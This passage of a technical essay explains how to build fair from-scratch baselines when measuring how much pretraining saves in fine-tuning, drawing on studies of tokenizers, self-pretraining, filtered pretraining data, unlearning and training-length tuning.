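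That explanation is specific to DNA, which is a reason not to carry these results over to language models. Xu and colleagues point out that BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, dramatically outperformed networks trained only on each language task. A small fresh network competes well with a pretrained one when short patterns or recent values provide most of the useful information, but it will probably do much worse on a task that needs broad knowledge of language.

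### The vocabulary is part of the architecture

A model's tokenizer cuts the input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A pretrained language model is tied to its vocabulary because it has learned separate weights for each token. *BioBERT* (2019), which continued BERT's training on biomedical text, kept the original vocabulary partly to reuse BERT's weights. A fresh model has no learned weights to preserve, so it can use a different vocabulary.

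Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, trained PubMedBERT from random starting weights. It has BERT's architecture but its own vocabulary, built from the abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. BERT's tokenizer cuts "acetyltransferase" into seven pieces, while PubMedBERT's vocabulary contains the whole word. *The Effects of In-domain Corpus Size on pre-training BERT* (2022) built a similar vocabulary from PubMed articles and found that it shared only 52% of its entries with BERT's.

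PubMedBERT is fresh only in that its pretraining skips general text. It is still pretrained on PubMed before fine-tuning on 13 biomedical datasets. In the table below, one unit of training is the length of BERT's original run.

| Starting weights | Vocabulary | Training on PubMed | Benchmark score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained on general text | general | 1 unit | 80.34 |
| Pretrained on general text | PubMed | 1 unit | 80.03 |
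| Random | PubMed | 1 unit | 80.23 |
| Random | PubMed | 2 units | 81.16 |

After one unit on PubMed, the fresh model matched both models that had started from general text. General pretraining therefore saved almost nothing, giving a ratio of about 1. If the compute for general pretraining is also counted, the fresh model used half as much in total.

The vocabulary's own contribution is less clear. Changing only the vocabulary of the models pretrained on general text lowered the score slightly. Gu and colleagues also compared PubMedBERT with a version that used BERT's vocabulary and scored 79.96, but that version also started from BERT's weights. The longest fresh run scored 1.1 points higher than the model that started on general text and used the PubMed vocabulary, but about 70% of that lead comes from two question-answering datasets, one of which has only 140 test questions.

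The tokenizer has a much larger effect with DNA. DNABERT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, which merges frequently adjacent letters into longer tokens. When Karpinsky and colleagues gave the convolutional networks this kind of tokenizer instead of single letters, U-Net's average fell from 57.8 to 34.5 and ConvNova's from 61.1 to 49.7. Both networks were pretrained, but pretraining had changed each one's average by less than a point. A fresh U-Net with DNABERT-2's tokenizer would therefore probably score below a fresh copy of DNABERT-2, which scored 46.0. A tester who changed the network but kept the tokenizer could wrongly conclude that the original architecture was a fair baseline.

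Loss per token is also not comparable between models with different vocabularies. One model may encode "acetyltransferase" as one token and another as seven, so the target level should be a task score or a loss per character. The vocabulary also affects compute. In a dataset on drug interactions, the average input was 106 tokens with BERT's general vocabulary and 76 with PubMedBERT's, so the same number of examples takes 1.4 times as much compute with BERT's vocabulary, even if both networks have the same N.

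A smaller network can also save less compute than its size suggests if it processes more tokens per sequence. DNABERT-2's tokens cover about five letters each, while ConvNova reads one letter at a time. By C ≈ 6ND, the largest ConvNova, with 27.4 million parameters, needs slightly more compute per sequence than DNABERT-2, with 117 million. The smallest ConvNova, with 1.7 million, needs about a fourteenth as much as DNABERT-2.

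### Does the architecture already know the task?

One objection to the free-choice baseline is that a well-chosen architecture contains knowledge of the task, so the fresh model does not really start from nothing. There is good evidence that architecture alone can contribute to accuracy. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim trained only a simple classifier on the outputs of networks with random weights. Average accuracy was 0.664, compared with 0.689 when the same networks had their pretrained weights.

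This built-in help cancels out in the same-network baseline, where both models share it, but not when the fresh model can have a different architecture. ConvNova's designers compared kernel sizes and dilation rates on histone tasks, and histone marks make up 10 of the 28 datasets on which ConvNova did so well against DNABERT-2. But U-Net, which was not designed for DNA, beat DNABERT-2's fresh copy by 11.5 points on average, so DNA-specific design cannot explain most of ConvNova's advantage.

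Automated search reveals some of this knowledge. Xu and colleagues ran their search 15 times on each of three genomics datasets, and the resulting designs clustered by dataset. The search had put information about each task into the architecture, but it had obtained that information from the task data. Each design consists of 18 numbers, a kernel size and a dilation rate for each of nine layers. With ten options for each number, a design would take about 60 bits to specify, and even the smallest of the 18 datasets has more than 5,000 labels. A search like this needs extra compute but no outside knowledge to choose a design.

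The tester can count that compute as part of the baseline's total. Xu and colleagues report the compute used for genomics in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), and the comparison with NT-Multispecies depends heavily on which compute is counted.

| Costs counted | Searched network | Fine-tuning NT-Multispecies | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final training run only | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
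| Search and tuning for the fresh network only | 2.18 | 0.28 | 7.8 |
| Search and tuning for both | 2.18 | 3.08 | 0.7 |

These are not strict savings ratios, because the models reached different scores and the tuning compute for NT-Multispecies is estimated at ten fine-tuning runs. Still, fine-tuning appears to use almost eight times less compute than training from scratch if the search is counted only for the from-scratch model, but more if it is counted for both.

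Nobody can count human experience in the same way. Xu and colleagues chose to search among convolutional networks because hand-tuned ones had succeeded before. In forecasting, they switched to autoregression after the search did poorly, and the 0.2 GPU-hours they report for tuning the autoregression don't include that search. Public designs are fair to use if "hard to learn" means hard for a competent engineer with today's methods. But if it means hard for a learner that knows nothing about the field, the free-choice baseline makes the task look easier than it is.

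### Matching the baseline to the question

The same-network baseline, which shows what the starting weights contribute, must also keep the tokenizer, and its result applies only to that network. The free-choice baseline suits the other two questions, which are how hard the task is and which route uses fewer resources when search and tuning are counted on both sides. Someone may always find a better fresh network, so a free-choice savings ratio is an upper limit that can fall later even if the pretrained model doesn't change. The best size for a given amount of compute can be calculated, at least roughly, without a search.

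A tester looking for a latent capability has reason to run both baselines. On splice sites, DNABERT-2 led its fresh copy by 29 points but trailed ConvNova by 1, so its lead over the copy is weak evidence of a latent capability. On human protein binding, DNABERT-2 led the copy by 37 points and ConvNova by 23. On that task, pretraining supplied something that neither convolutional network could learn from the task data.

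## What data should the fresh model be trained on?

In most same-network comparisons, the fresh model trains only on the task data. A tester can add other data, and each addition rules out one possible explanation for the pretrained model's lead.

| Training data for the fresh model | What the measured saving still includes |
| --- | --- |
| The fine-tuning set alone | Everything that pretraining contributed to the weights |
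| The fine-tuning set, with self-pretraining on its inputs first | What pretraining contributed beyond what the task's own inputs can teach |
| General data without material on the capability, then the fine-tuning set | What the removed material contributed |
| Any mixture that helps | The lead over the best training recipe available |

### Learning from the inputs as well as the labels

Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. Each label carries at most one bit of information, while the review may run to 2,000 characters, so a fresh classifier that learns only from labels gets very little out of each example. A pretrained language model learned by predicting text, so it differs from this classifier in its training objective as well as its training data.

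Self-pretraining removes the difference in training method between the fresh network and the fine-tuned one. The fresh network first learns to predict either the next token or hidden tokens in the task dataset's inputs, and then it learns the labels. It uses no outside data.

In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) tried this on Long Range Arena, a benchmark of six classification tasks with long inputs. The tasks are to work out nested list operations, judge film reviews read one character at a time, compare pairs of documents, recognise objects in pictures, and trace paths through pictures of two sizes. The network receives each picture as a single line of up to 16,384 pixels.

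An earlier study had reported an average accuracy of 53.66% for a transformer trained on the labels alone. With models of the same size, self-pretraining raised the average to 81.34% when the network predicted hidden tokens and 81.81% when it predicted the next token. Some of that rise may come from differences between the two studies' training methods. Amos and colleagues also trained larger transformers both ways, which averaged 74.28% from labels alone and 86.21% after self-pretraining, so this 12-point gap is a safer estimate of what self-pretraining adds.

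Self-pretraining takes extra compute, so the researchers checked in an appendix to the paper whether longer training would explain the gain. They fixed the total at 150 passes over the data for object recognition and 30 for film reviews, and varied how many went to self-pretraining.

| Share of passes spent on self-pretraining | Object recognition | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.04 | 79.08 |
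| 20% | 84.45 | 90.20 |
| 40% | 84.95 | 90.56 |
| 60% | 84.32 | 90.65 |

The transformer gained 9 to 12 points without additional passes. S4, an architecture designed for long sequences, gained at most 2 points on film reviews and nothing on object recognition. The choice of data therefore matters most when the fresh network's architecture doesn't suit the task, as is often true of a copy of a large language model.

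Training on labels alone failed in two ways. In most runs, the network fitted its training labels almost perfectly and then stopped improving on new examples. On the larger path-tracing pictures, after two days on four processors, it got no more than 52% of its own training examples right, where guessing would give 50%. A day of self-pretraining followed by a day of fine-tuning reached at least 78%. A tester who used the labels-only network as the baseline would find no amount of data that reached the target and might report an enormous saving.

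The problem is worst with small datasets, which are typical of savings comparisons. When Amos and colleagues cut the film-review and object-recognition datasets to small fractions of their size, self-pretraining improved S4's scores by as much as 30%. Self-pretraining can also make up for a smaller network. On object recognition, a self-pretrained transformer with 300,000 parameters scored 76.36, slightly more than one with 3 million parameters trained on labels alone. But self-pretraining made a transformer slightly worse at estimating breathing rate from body signals, so a tester should train the baseline with and without it and keep the better one.

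The same paper shows how this choice can change the conclusion about a pretrained language model. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia and a copy with random weights, and report averages of 68.04 and 62.76. These averages are not quite comparable, because the first matches the individual scores only if the larger path-tracing task counts as 50%, and the second only if that task is left out. Over the five tasks that both models completed, the averages are 71.64 and 62.76, so pretraining raised the average by 8.9 points.

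On the same five tasks, the researchers' own transformer averaged 72.19 when trained on labels alone and 84.86 after self-pretraining. Pythia's pretraining looks valuable when the model is compared with its fresh copy, but Pythia still scores 13 points below the self-pretrained transformer, which saw no outside data. The second comparison changes the architecture as well as the data, and it puts Pythia at a disadvantage because the model had to process single characters and pixels instead of the tokens it had learned.

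Self-pretraining makes no difference when the target is a loss on text. In Hernandez and colleagues' Python experiments, the fresh models already learned by predicting their inputs, so weak labels can't explain why pretraining on English saved so much Python data.

### General features or the capability itself

The main objection to random-weight baselines, based on those Python savings, is that a large saving may reflect general skill with text rather than the target capability. A network with random weights has to learn even that names recur and that opening brackets need closing ones.

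But the English text might have contained enough Python to explain the result, so Hernandez and colleagues checked. Before any fine-tuning, their larger text-pretrained models predicted Python about as well as fresh models trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text dataset, or roughly 72 million characters. If stray Python in the text explained this, adding another 0.3% of Python to the pretraining data should have doubled the models' effective Python data. It rose 4.5-fold instead, so the researchers concluded that most of the transfer came from the English text.

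The conclusion holds up, with one complication. Suppose stray Python made up a share t of the text, each character of it was worth m characters of Python on its own, and the rest of the text contributed g. In percentages of the text dataset,

m·t + g = 0.3 before the addition

m·(t + 0.3) + g = 4.5 × 0.3 = 1.35 after it

Subtracting gives 0.3m = 1.05, so m = 3.5. A character of Python mixed into English was worth 3.5 characters of Python alone. If g was zero, stray Python making up 0.3 / 3.5 ≈ 0.09% of the text would have been enough to produce the whole effect. Even then, the Python itself would account for only 29% of the effective data, and the surrounding English would supply the rest by making each character of Python more useful. English accounts for most of the effect either way, but the check leaves open whether it could have had that effect without any Python.

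An artificial language allows a cleaner test, because the researchers know exactly which rules a network has learned. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on a grammar with four levels of rules, from single tokens up to whole sequences. They then fine-tuned the networks on sequences that used only half of the rules. The networks soon stopped using the other half, but tests of their internal activity showed that they still represented them.

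Next, Luo and colleagues trained a network on the full grammar again and counted the steps until the deleted rules were back to nearly their normal frequency. For comparison, they trained the same architecture from random weights. At the three upper levels, the deleted rules came back much faster than the fresh network learned them, so the savings ratio correctly indicated a latent capability. Two other results were misleading:

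- At the bottom level, relearning took longer than learning from scratch, even while the representations were intact. A fresh network picks up these rules in very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned network had to undo their suppression.
- After very long fine-tuning, when the tests no longer found the deleted rules in the network, the top-level rules still came back faster than a fresh network learned them.

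The second case is a small example of the general-features objection. A likely reason for the saving is that the network had retained the rest of the grammar. The comparison with random weights comes from a single run, so the exact pattern may not be reliable.

A fairer baseline would have the same general knowledge and lack only the capability. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) gives a simple example from robotics, in which models learned a task, lost it while learning others, and then trained on it again. A pretrained model regained its best success rate in under 10% of the steps it had first needed, a savings ratio above 10. It had the same general pretraining both times, so general features alone can't account for the saving. A network without pretraining often needed at least as many steps to relearn the task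 as to learn it.

### Removing the capability from the pretraining data

When a model picked up a capability in pretraining, the first learning run is missing, so a filtered-pretraining baseline takes its place. The tester removes material on the capability from the general data, pretrains a fresh model on the rest, and fine-tunes it in the same way as the model under test. The savings ratio then compares only the fine-tuning each model needs. Because both models have general features, the ratio reflects what the removed material contributed.

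Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built such a baseline for a case where prompting could not reveal the capability. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter network on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second network of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to imitate the English-only one's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

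Finally, the researchers trained each network on Korean for 500 steps, trying several learning rates and taking the best result at each point. The bilingual network learned Korean quickly and the English-only network slowly. A third network, which had started from random weights and had also learned to imitate the English-only one, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only network. Imitation training therefore didn't explain the bilingual network's speed. The bilingual network's weights still held something useful for Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

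The bilingual network had also processed twice as many tokens in pretraining, which might have made it a faster learner in general. A second experiment, on multiplication and division, avoided this confound and had the same result. Both networks pretrained for 1,000 steps, and the filtered one received extra English in place of the missing arithmetic problems.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without documents on a sensitive area of biology. They repeated a little of the filtered data so that the token counts matched. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps, and the filtered models' scores stayed low throughout.

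The unfiltered model learned the subject in pretraining, so it needed no fine-tuning and has no savings ratio. The useful comparison is with models that also learned the subject in pretraining but were then trained to suppress it. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing suppression methods. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as the suppressed ones, which puts the savings ratio above 10. The experiment sets no upper limit on the ratio because the filtered models never caught up.

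O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The models had kept their general reading ability, as a filtered baseline should.

Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice benchmark, where random guessing would score 25%. A filtered model could therefore reach a modest target score by learning this kind of shortcut, which would make the saving from fine-tuning look too small. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

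### How the filter changes the result

Filters that remove the same subject can produce very different baselines. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used three methods to filter medicine out of the pretraining data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The first removed whole documents, the second left medical tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, and the third replaced each medical token with a blank marker.

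They also took models that had learned medicine and applied an unlearning method to suppress it. They then fine-tuned every model on medical articles until it matched the loss of an ordinary, unfiltered model, choosing the learning rate that got each one there fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, the results give these savings ratios for the model with suppressed knowledge:

| Filter used for the baseline | Savings ratio in fine-tuning tokens |
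| --- | --- |
| Remove whole documents | 1.5 |
| Keep medical tokens but don't train on them | 3 |
| Replace medical tokens with a blank marker | 13 |

The suppressed model is the same in each row, but a tester would see little sign of latent medical knowledge with the first baseline and a lot with the last.

The ratio may be low because the document filter let too much medical text through. A document about travel can mention a vaccine, and a filter that judges whole documents will often keep it. The blank-marker filter caught more, which fits the pretraining results. An unfiltered model could match the blank-marker baseline's medical loss with about 1/7,000 of that baseline's pretraining compute, compared with about 1/30 for the document-filtered baseline.

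A filter can also remove so much that the baseline lacks general features as well as the capability, which makes the saving look too large. The token-level filters slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine. When Rathi and Radford set a filter to remove more text, the models also got worse at predicting text unrelated to medicine. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to risk removing too much, and their stricter filter removed 8.42% of all pretraining documents. A tester could train one baseline with a lenient filter and another with a strict one, and report the range of savings.

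Small errors in filtering the training data matter. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more random mistakes made the filter much less effective. This is consistent with the contamination check, in which a character of Python was worth more than three characters when it appeared among English text. Rathi and Radford also recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from English training documents with occasional French phrases.

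Even with a perfect classifier, researchers would have to decide what counts as material on the capability. In a test for Python, for example, they would have to decide whether the filter should also remove Java. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, switching half of the pretraining data to code in other languages gave models that had no fine-tuning about ten times as much effective Python data. Both baselines are reasonable, but the saving measures knowledge of Python if the filter removes Python alone, and also includes general programming skill if it removes all code.

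It may be impossible to cleanly separate the data that builds a capability from the rest. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier removes text about medicine, but text that builds a capability may not mention the subject. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) adds that even a model that never saw the removed data may learn about it when fine-tuned on other data. The filtered baseline would then learn part of the capability from related subjects, and the saving from fine-tuning would shrink.

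O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as writing toxic text. If they are right, a filtered baseline suits a test for a body of facts or a particular language much better than a test for persuasion or planning. Almost any large collection of text contains examples of persuasion and planning, and a filter strict enough to remove them would probably remove much of the general data too.

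### What a filtered baseline costs

Filtering the training data takes little compute compared with pretraining the baseline. O'Brien and colleagues used a list of keywords to pick out suspect documents and a small classifier to check them, and the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the compute used in training. Their models processed 550 billion tokens in pretraining and 305 million in the fine-tuning test, so pretraining each filtered model took about 1,800 times as much compute as the test.

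A smaller pair of models would take less compute to train, but its savings ratio may not hold for larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering set larger models back further, and the suppressed models' lead over the filtered ones in fine-tuning also grew with size. If this trend holds, the ratio from a small pair would underestimate the ratio for a large one.

Lee and colleagues describe a partial shortcut. It starts from the model that has the capability:

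1. Suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Damage the weights by shrinking them and adding random noise.
3. Train the damaged network to imitate the suppressed one until its general performance recovers.

At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model relearned the capability as slowly as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method took 60 to 80% of the compute needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Its success also depends on the unlearning done in the first step. In the arithmetic experiment, the unlearning method that left the most multiplication and division ability intact also gave the least convincing result after imitation.

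### Mixtures and synthetic text

If the tester wants to know how easily anyone could obtain the capability, there is no reason to restrict the fresh model's data. The contamination check suggests how much a mixture can help, since English text multiplied the value of a small amount of Python. But if the mixture grows to include the original pretraining data, the fresh model becomes a second copy of the pretrained one, and the saving disappears regardless of what the weights contain. A savings ratio against an unrestricted mixture is useful for comparing how much training each approach takes, but it is a poor measure of latent capability.

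Synthetic text can bring pretraining into the baseline less visibly. When task data is scarce, a fresh model usually has to train on it repeatedly. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, offer an alternative called SynPro, which rewrites the available documents in new words and formats. They trained models with 400 million to 2 billion parameters from random weights, each on a tenth of the text suited to its size. Adding the rewritten versions made the same documents worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repetition alone did.

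If that gain carried over to a savings comparison, a ratio of 40 could fall to about 8. But the fresh model would no longer be independent of pretraining, because the programs that rewrite its documents start from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, a pretrained language model. A second pretrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, checks whether the rewriting is faithful. For one of the two kinds of rewriting, it was trained to do this on 10,000 labels from a third pretrained model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

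Yu and Xiong reward faithful rewriting to keep the generator's own knowledge out of the text. The judge trained on Gemini's labels was right on 95% of held-out examples, so some outside facts could still get in. A faithful rewrite can also pass on skills, such as clear phrasing or a sense of which details matter. At the two larger sizes, models trained on the rewritten text outperformed models trained on the same amount of new human text. Part of that advantage may come from format, because some of the rewriting turns documents into questions and answers, and many of the tests are question-answering tasks.

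In a test of latent capability, the simplest solution is to leave synthetic text out of the baseline's training data. If there is too little task data for that, the tester can fine-tune the pretrained model on the same synthetic text, so that both models benefit from the generator, or train the generator on only the task data.

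## How long should the fresh model be trained, and how carefully tuned?

A fresh model has more to learn than a pretrained one, so it usually needs longer training. Stopping it early makes the saving from fine-tuning look too large. One of the four stopping rules a tester can choose from uses validation data, which are examples the tester keeps out of training to decide when to stop and which settings to keep.

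| Stopping rule | What the tester learns | What follows for the savings ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same number of steps for both models | Which model is ahead at that point | Whether the ratio in steps is above or below 1, but not its size |
| Same compute for both models | Which model is better for that budget | Whether the ratio in compute is above or below 1, but not its size |
| Each model trains until its validation score stops improving | The best score each can get from the dataset | The savings in data, if the tester repeats this with datasets of several sizes |
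| Each model trains until it reaches the target level | How much training each one needed | The savings in compute, if both models get there |

If both runs use the same network and batch size (the number of examples per step), the same number of steps takes the same compute. If the fresh network is smaller, it can train for more steps with the same compute.

The learning rate makes it hard to train a model to a target level. Most runs lower the rate towards the end, and performance jumps when they do. A model stopped halfway through a long run therefore looks worse than one whose run was planned to end there. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, give every run its own learning rate schedule and report main results only after the rate has reached zero. A tester who does the same needs several complete runs of different lengths to find the shortest one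 that reaches the target.

### A lead that shrinks with training

The best-known test of training length comes from image recognition. In 2018, most programs that find objects in pictures (detectors) started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained the same detector from pretrained and from random weights on 118,000 photographs from another collection, COCO. They tried five training lengths, with 16 images per step, and scored the results by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100.

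| Training steps | Fresh network, AP | Pretrained network, AP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

The pretrained network leads by 3.5 points at 180,000 steps, a normal length for fine-tuning, but has no lead at 540,000 steps. A larger network trained from scratch showed the same pattern, starting 3.6 points behind its pretrained version and finishing 0.5 points ahead.

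These scores also give a savings ratio for each target level, using the shortest run that reached it.

| Target AP | Steps, pretrained | Steps, fresh | Savings in task compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40.3 | 180,000 | 360,000 | 2 |
| 40.9 | 360,000 | 540,000 | 1.5 |
| 41.1 | 540,000 | 540,000 | 1 |
| 41.3 | not reached | 540,000 | below 1 |

The ratios are rough because they come from only five training lengths and differences of 0.2 points may be chance. But the saving clearly shrinks as the target rises, so a tester should report the ratios for several targets.

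Kaiming He and colleagues kept settings that earlier researchers had chosen for fine-tuning, so favourable tuning does not explain why the fresh network caught up. They changed only the training length and the method of normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network at a workable scale. The usual normalisation method for fine-tuning reused statistics from pretraining, which a fresh network doesn't have.

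Kaiming He and colleagues also counted the total number of images each network had seen. The pretrained network made 100 passes over ImageNet and about 24 over COCO during fine-tuning, or roughly 131 million images. The fresh network made about 72 passes over COCO, or 8.5 million images, so the pretrained network had seen 15 times as many. But COCO images are much larger, and the totals in pixels are almost equal, at about 9.4 trillion for the pretrained network and 9.1 trillion for the fresh one. The researchers suggest that a fresh network needs a large total amount of data, arguably measured in pixels, because it still has to learn basic features such as edges and textures.

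With less task data, the fresh network eventually stopped catching up.

| COCO training images | Pretrained network, AP | Fresh network, AP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 10,000 images, the pretrained network needed 60,000 steps and the fresh one 220,000. Pretraining cut compute by a factor of 3.7 but saved almost no data. With 1,000 images, the fresh network fitted its training images as well as the pretrained one did but performed much worse on new ones. The compute savings ratio can't be calculated in that case because the fresh network never reaches the target.

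We can still put bounds on the savings ratio in data. The pretrained network scored 9.9 with 1,000 images, and the fresh one needs between 3,500 and 10,000 to match that, so the ratio is between 3.5 and 10. The pretrained network scored 16.0 with 3,500 images, and the fresh one needs fewer than 10,000 to match that, so the ratio is below 2.9.

The number of images also doesn't fully measure how much data there is. On PASCAL VOC, the fresh network had 15,000 images and trained for eight times as many steps as the fine-tuned one, but still scored 77.6 against 82.7. He and colleagues suspect the cause is that PASCAL VOC pictures contain fewer objects, 2.3 on average compared with about 7 in COCO.

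### Faster training without a better result

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python. The researchers fine-tuned GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of Python and were surprised that these did no better than models trained from scratch. They suggest that the fine-tuning dataset may have been too large for pretraining to matter. The pretrained models converged more quickly, so the researchers kept using them.

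Pretraining can therefore save compute without raising the performance a model can eventually reach. If a tester had trained both pretrained and fresh models until validation stopped improving, pretraining on text would have appeared to give Codex no benefit. Training them to a lower target would have shown a saving. The Codex result is compatible with the multiplier of 475 that the formula of Hernandez and colleagues gives for 300,000 characters, because the Codex dataset was about half a million times that size.

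Fine-tuning also stops saving compute at the crossovers in *ATLAS*, where the fresh 2-billion-parameter networks caught up with the fine-tuned ones after 144 to 283 billion tokens. At a crossover, both networks have the same loss after the same number of tokens, so the savings ratio is exactly 1. The ratio is above 1 for easier loss targets and below 1 for harder ones.

*ATLAS* also gives a formula for the compute C at which a fresh network with N parameters overtakes a fine-tuned one, but in two versions. The figure caption has C = 10,283,128 × N^1.65, while the main text has log(C) = 1,113,708 × N^1.65. We can check both against the measured crossovers using C ≈ 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens. For 2 billion parameters, the caption's version puts the crossover at about 1.9 trillion tokens, far outside the measured range. If the "log" is a mistake, the main text's version gives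 206 billion tokens, which fits the measurements. The exponent, which is the same in both versions, implies that a network with ten times the parameters needs about 4.5 times as many tokens to reach the crossover.

The networks in each pair used the same training settings, and the fine-tuned ones restarted the learning-rate schedule. Tuning the settings separately for each network might move the crossover in either direction.

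### Getting more from scarce data

When task data is scarcer, the fresh model has to repeat it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repetition is worth in more than 400 training runs. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that passed four times over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the value of repeated data as

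D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of new data that would be worth as much. The fitted constant R* was about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the unique data, 16 passes 10.5 times, and no number of passes more than 16 times.

In the invented example, fine-tuning needs 1 million tokens and a fresh copy of the network needs 40 million, with each token seen once. If the formula holds and only the fresh model repeats its data, the savings change as follows.

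| Passes by the fresh model | Unique tokens | Tokens processed | Savings in data | Savings in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 million | 40 million | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 10.8 million | 43 million | 11 | 43 |
| 16 | 3.8 million | 61 million | 4 | 61 |

The saving in data falls by a factor of ten, while the saving in compute rises by 50%. If the pretrained model is also allowed to repeat its examples, the saving in data will probably fall less.

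The table overstates how well a large fresh network would do, because the formula assumes that another pass never hurts. In practice, the network starts to memorise its training examples and its loss on new ones rises (overfitting). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this, which in its simplest form is P · R · N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repetitions and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. In the row with four passes, a 1-billion-parameter network has 93 parameters per unique token. The models trained for the paper had at most about 20, so its results don't show how soon such a network would overfit.

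Regularisation, meaning any change to training that discourages memorising, delays the problem. The most common kind is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Kim and colleagues trained language models on a fixed 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss achievable with unlimited compute. In their standard recipe, they tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the model size but left weight decay at its customary value of 0.1. The largest models did best with a value about 30 times as high.

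| Recipe for the fresh model | Data the standard recipe would need for the same loss | A savings ratio of 40 would become |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 1× | 40 |
| Tuned weight decay, one network of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09× | 19 |
| Average of five such networks | 3.75× | 11 |

Kim and colleagues also extrapolated to infinitely large models and infinitely many of them, and got 2.29 and 5.17. The last column assumes that their gains also hold for other datasets and target levels.

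An average of five networks no longer matches the pretrained one, but a single network can gain much of the same benefit. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter networks generate text together, then trained one new network of the same size on that text and the original tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single network trained on the original tokens alone. All the training data came from the same 200 million tokens, so this kind of synthetic text adds no outside knowledge to the baseline.

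Later work shows that the settings also determine when validation loss stops improving. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) trained models on 1 billion unique tokens and recorded how many passes over the data gave the lowest validation loss.

| Training settings | Best number of passes, 153 million parameters | Best number of passes, 1.5 billion parameters | Loss, 1.5 billion parameters |
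| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batches of 512 sequences | 40 | 8 | 3.124 |
| Best batch size | 112 | 20 | 2.977 |
| Best batch size and a recipe for repeated data | 240 | 32 | 2.946 |

In most cases, the best batch size was only 64 sequences. Min thinks the noisier steps from small batches act as regularisation. The recipe in the last row cuts the documents into new sequences on every pass, uses the same weights for the input and output vocabulary, and applies weight decay to them. A tester who used large batches and stopped the larger model at its best validation loss would have stopped after 8 passes, although better settings would have made 32 passes worthwhile.

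### The same search for both models

The fine-tuned model may benefit from better training as well. Kim and colleagues continued training a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. With smaller batches and repeated passes, its average score on three tests rose from 30.6 to 35.8. Improving only the fresh model's training makes the saving look too small, while improving only the fine-tuned model's training makes it look too large.

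Giving both models identical settings doesn't solve this. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why by comparing diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, with ordinary next-token models. Earlier studies had found that diffusion models do better when data is scarce. With 100 million tokens and a weight decay of 0.1 for both, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the next-token model's was 3.42. Most of the original gap came from a weight decay that was too weak for the next-token model.

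Fresh and pretrained models can differ in the same way. Strong weight decay was essential to Kim and colleagues' models trained from scratch, but it did not help the pretrained one learn mathematics. A fair rule is to give both models the same search and let each keep the settings that suit it:

- Tune the same settings for both, including at least the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes. If a model's best value lies at the edge of the range, extend the range.
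- Allow both searches the same number of runs.
- Use the same validation examples and the same early-stopping rule, which keeps the version of each model with the best validation score.
- Search again whenever the network size or the amount of task data changes.

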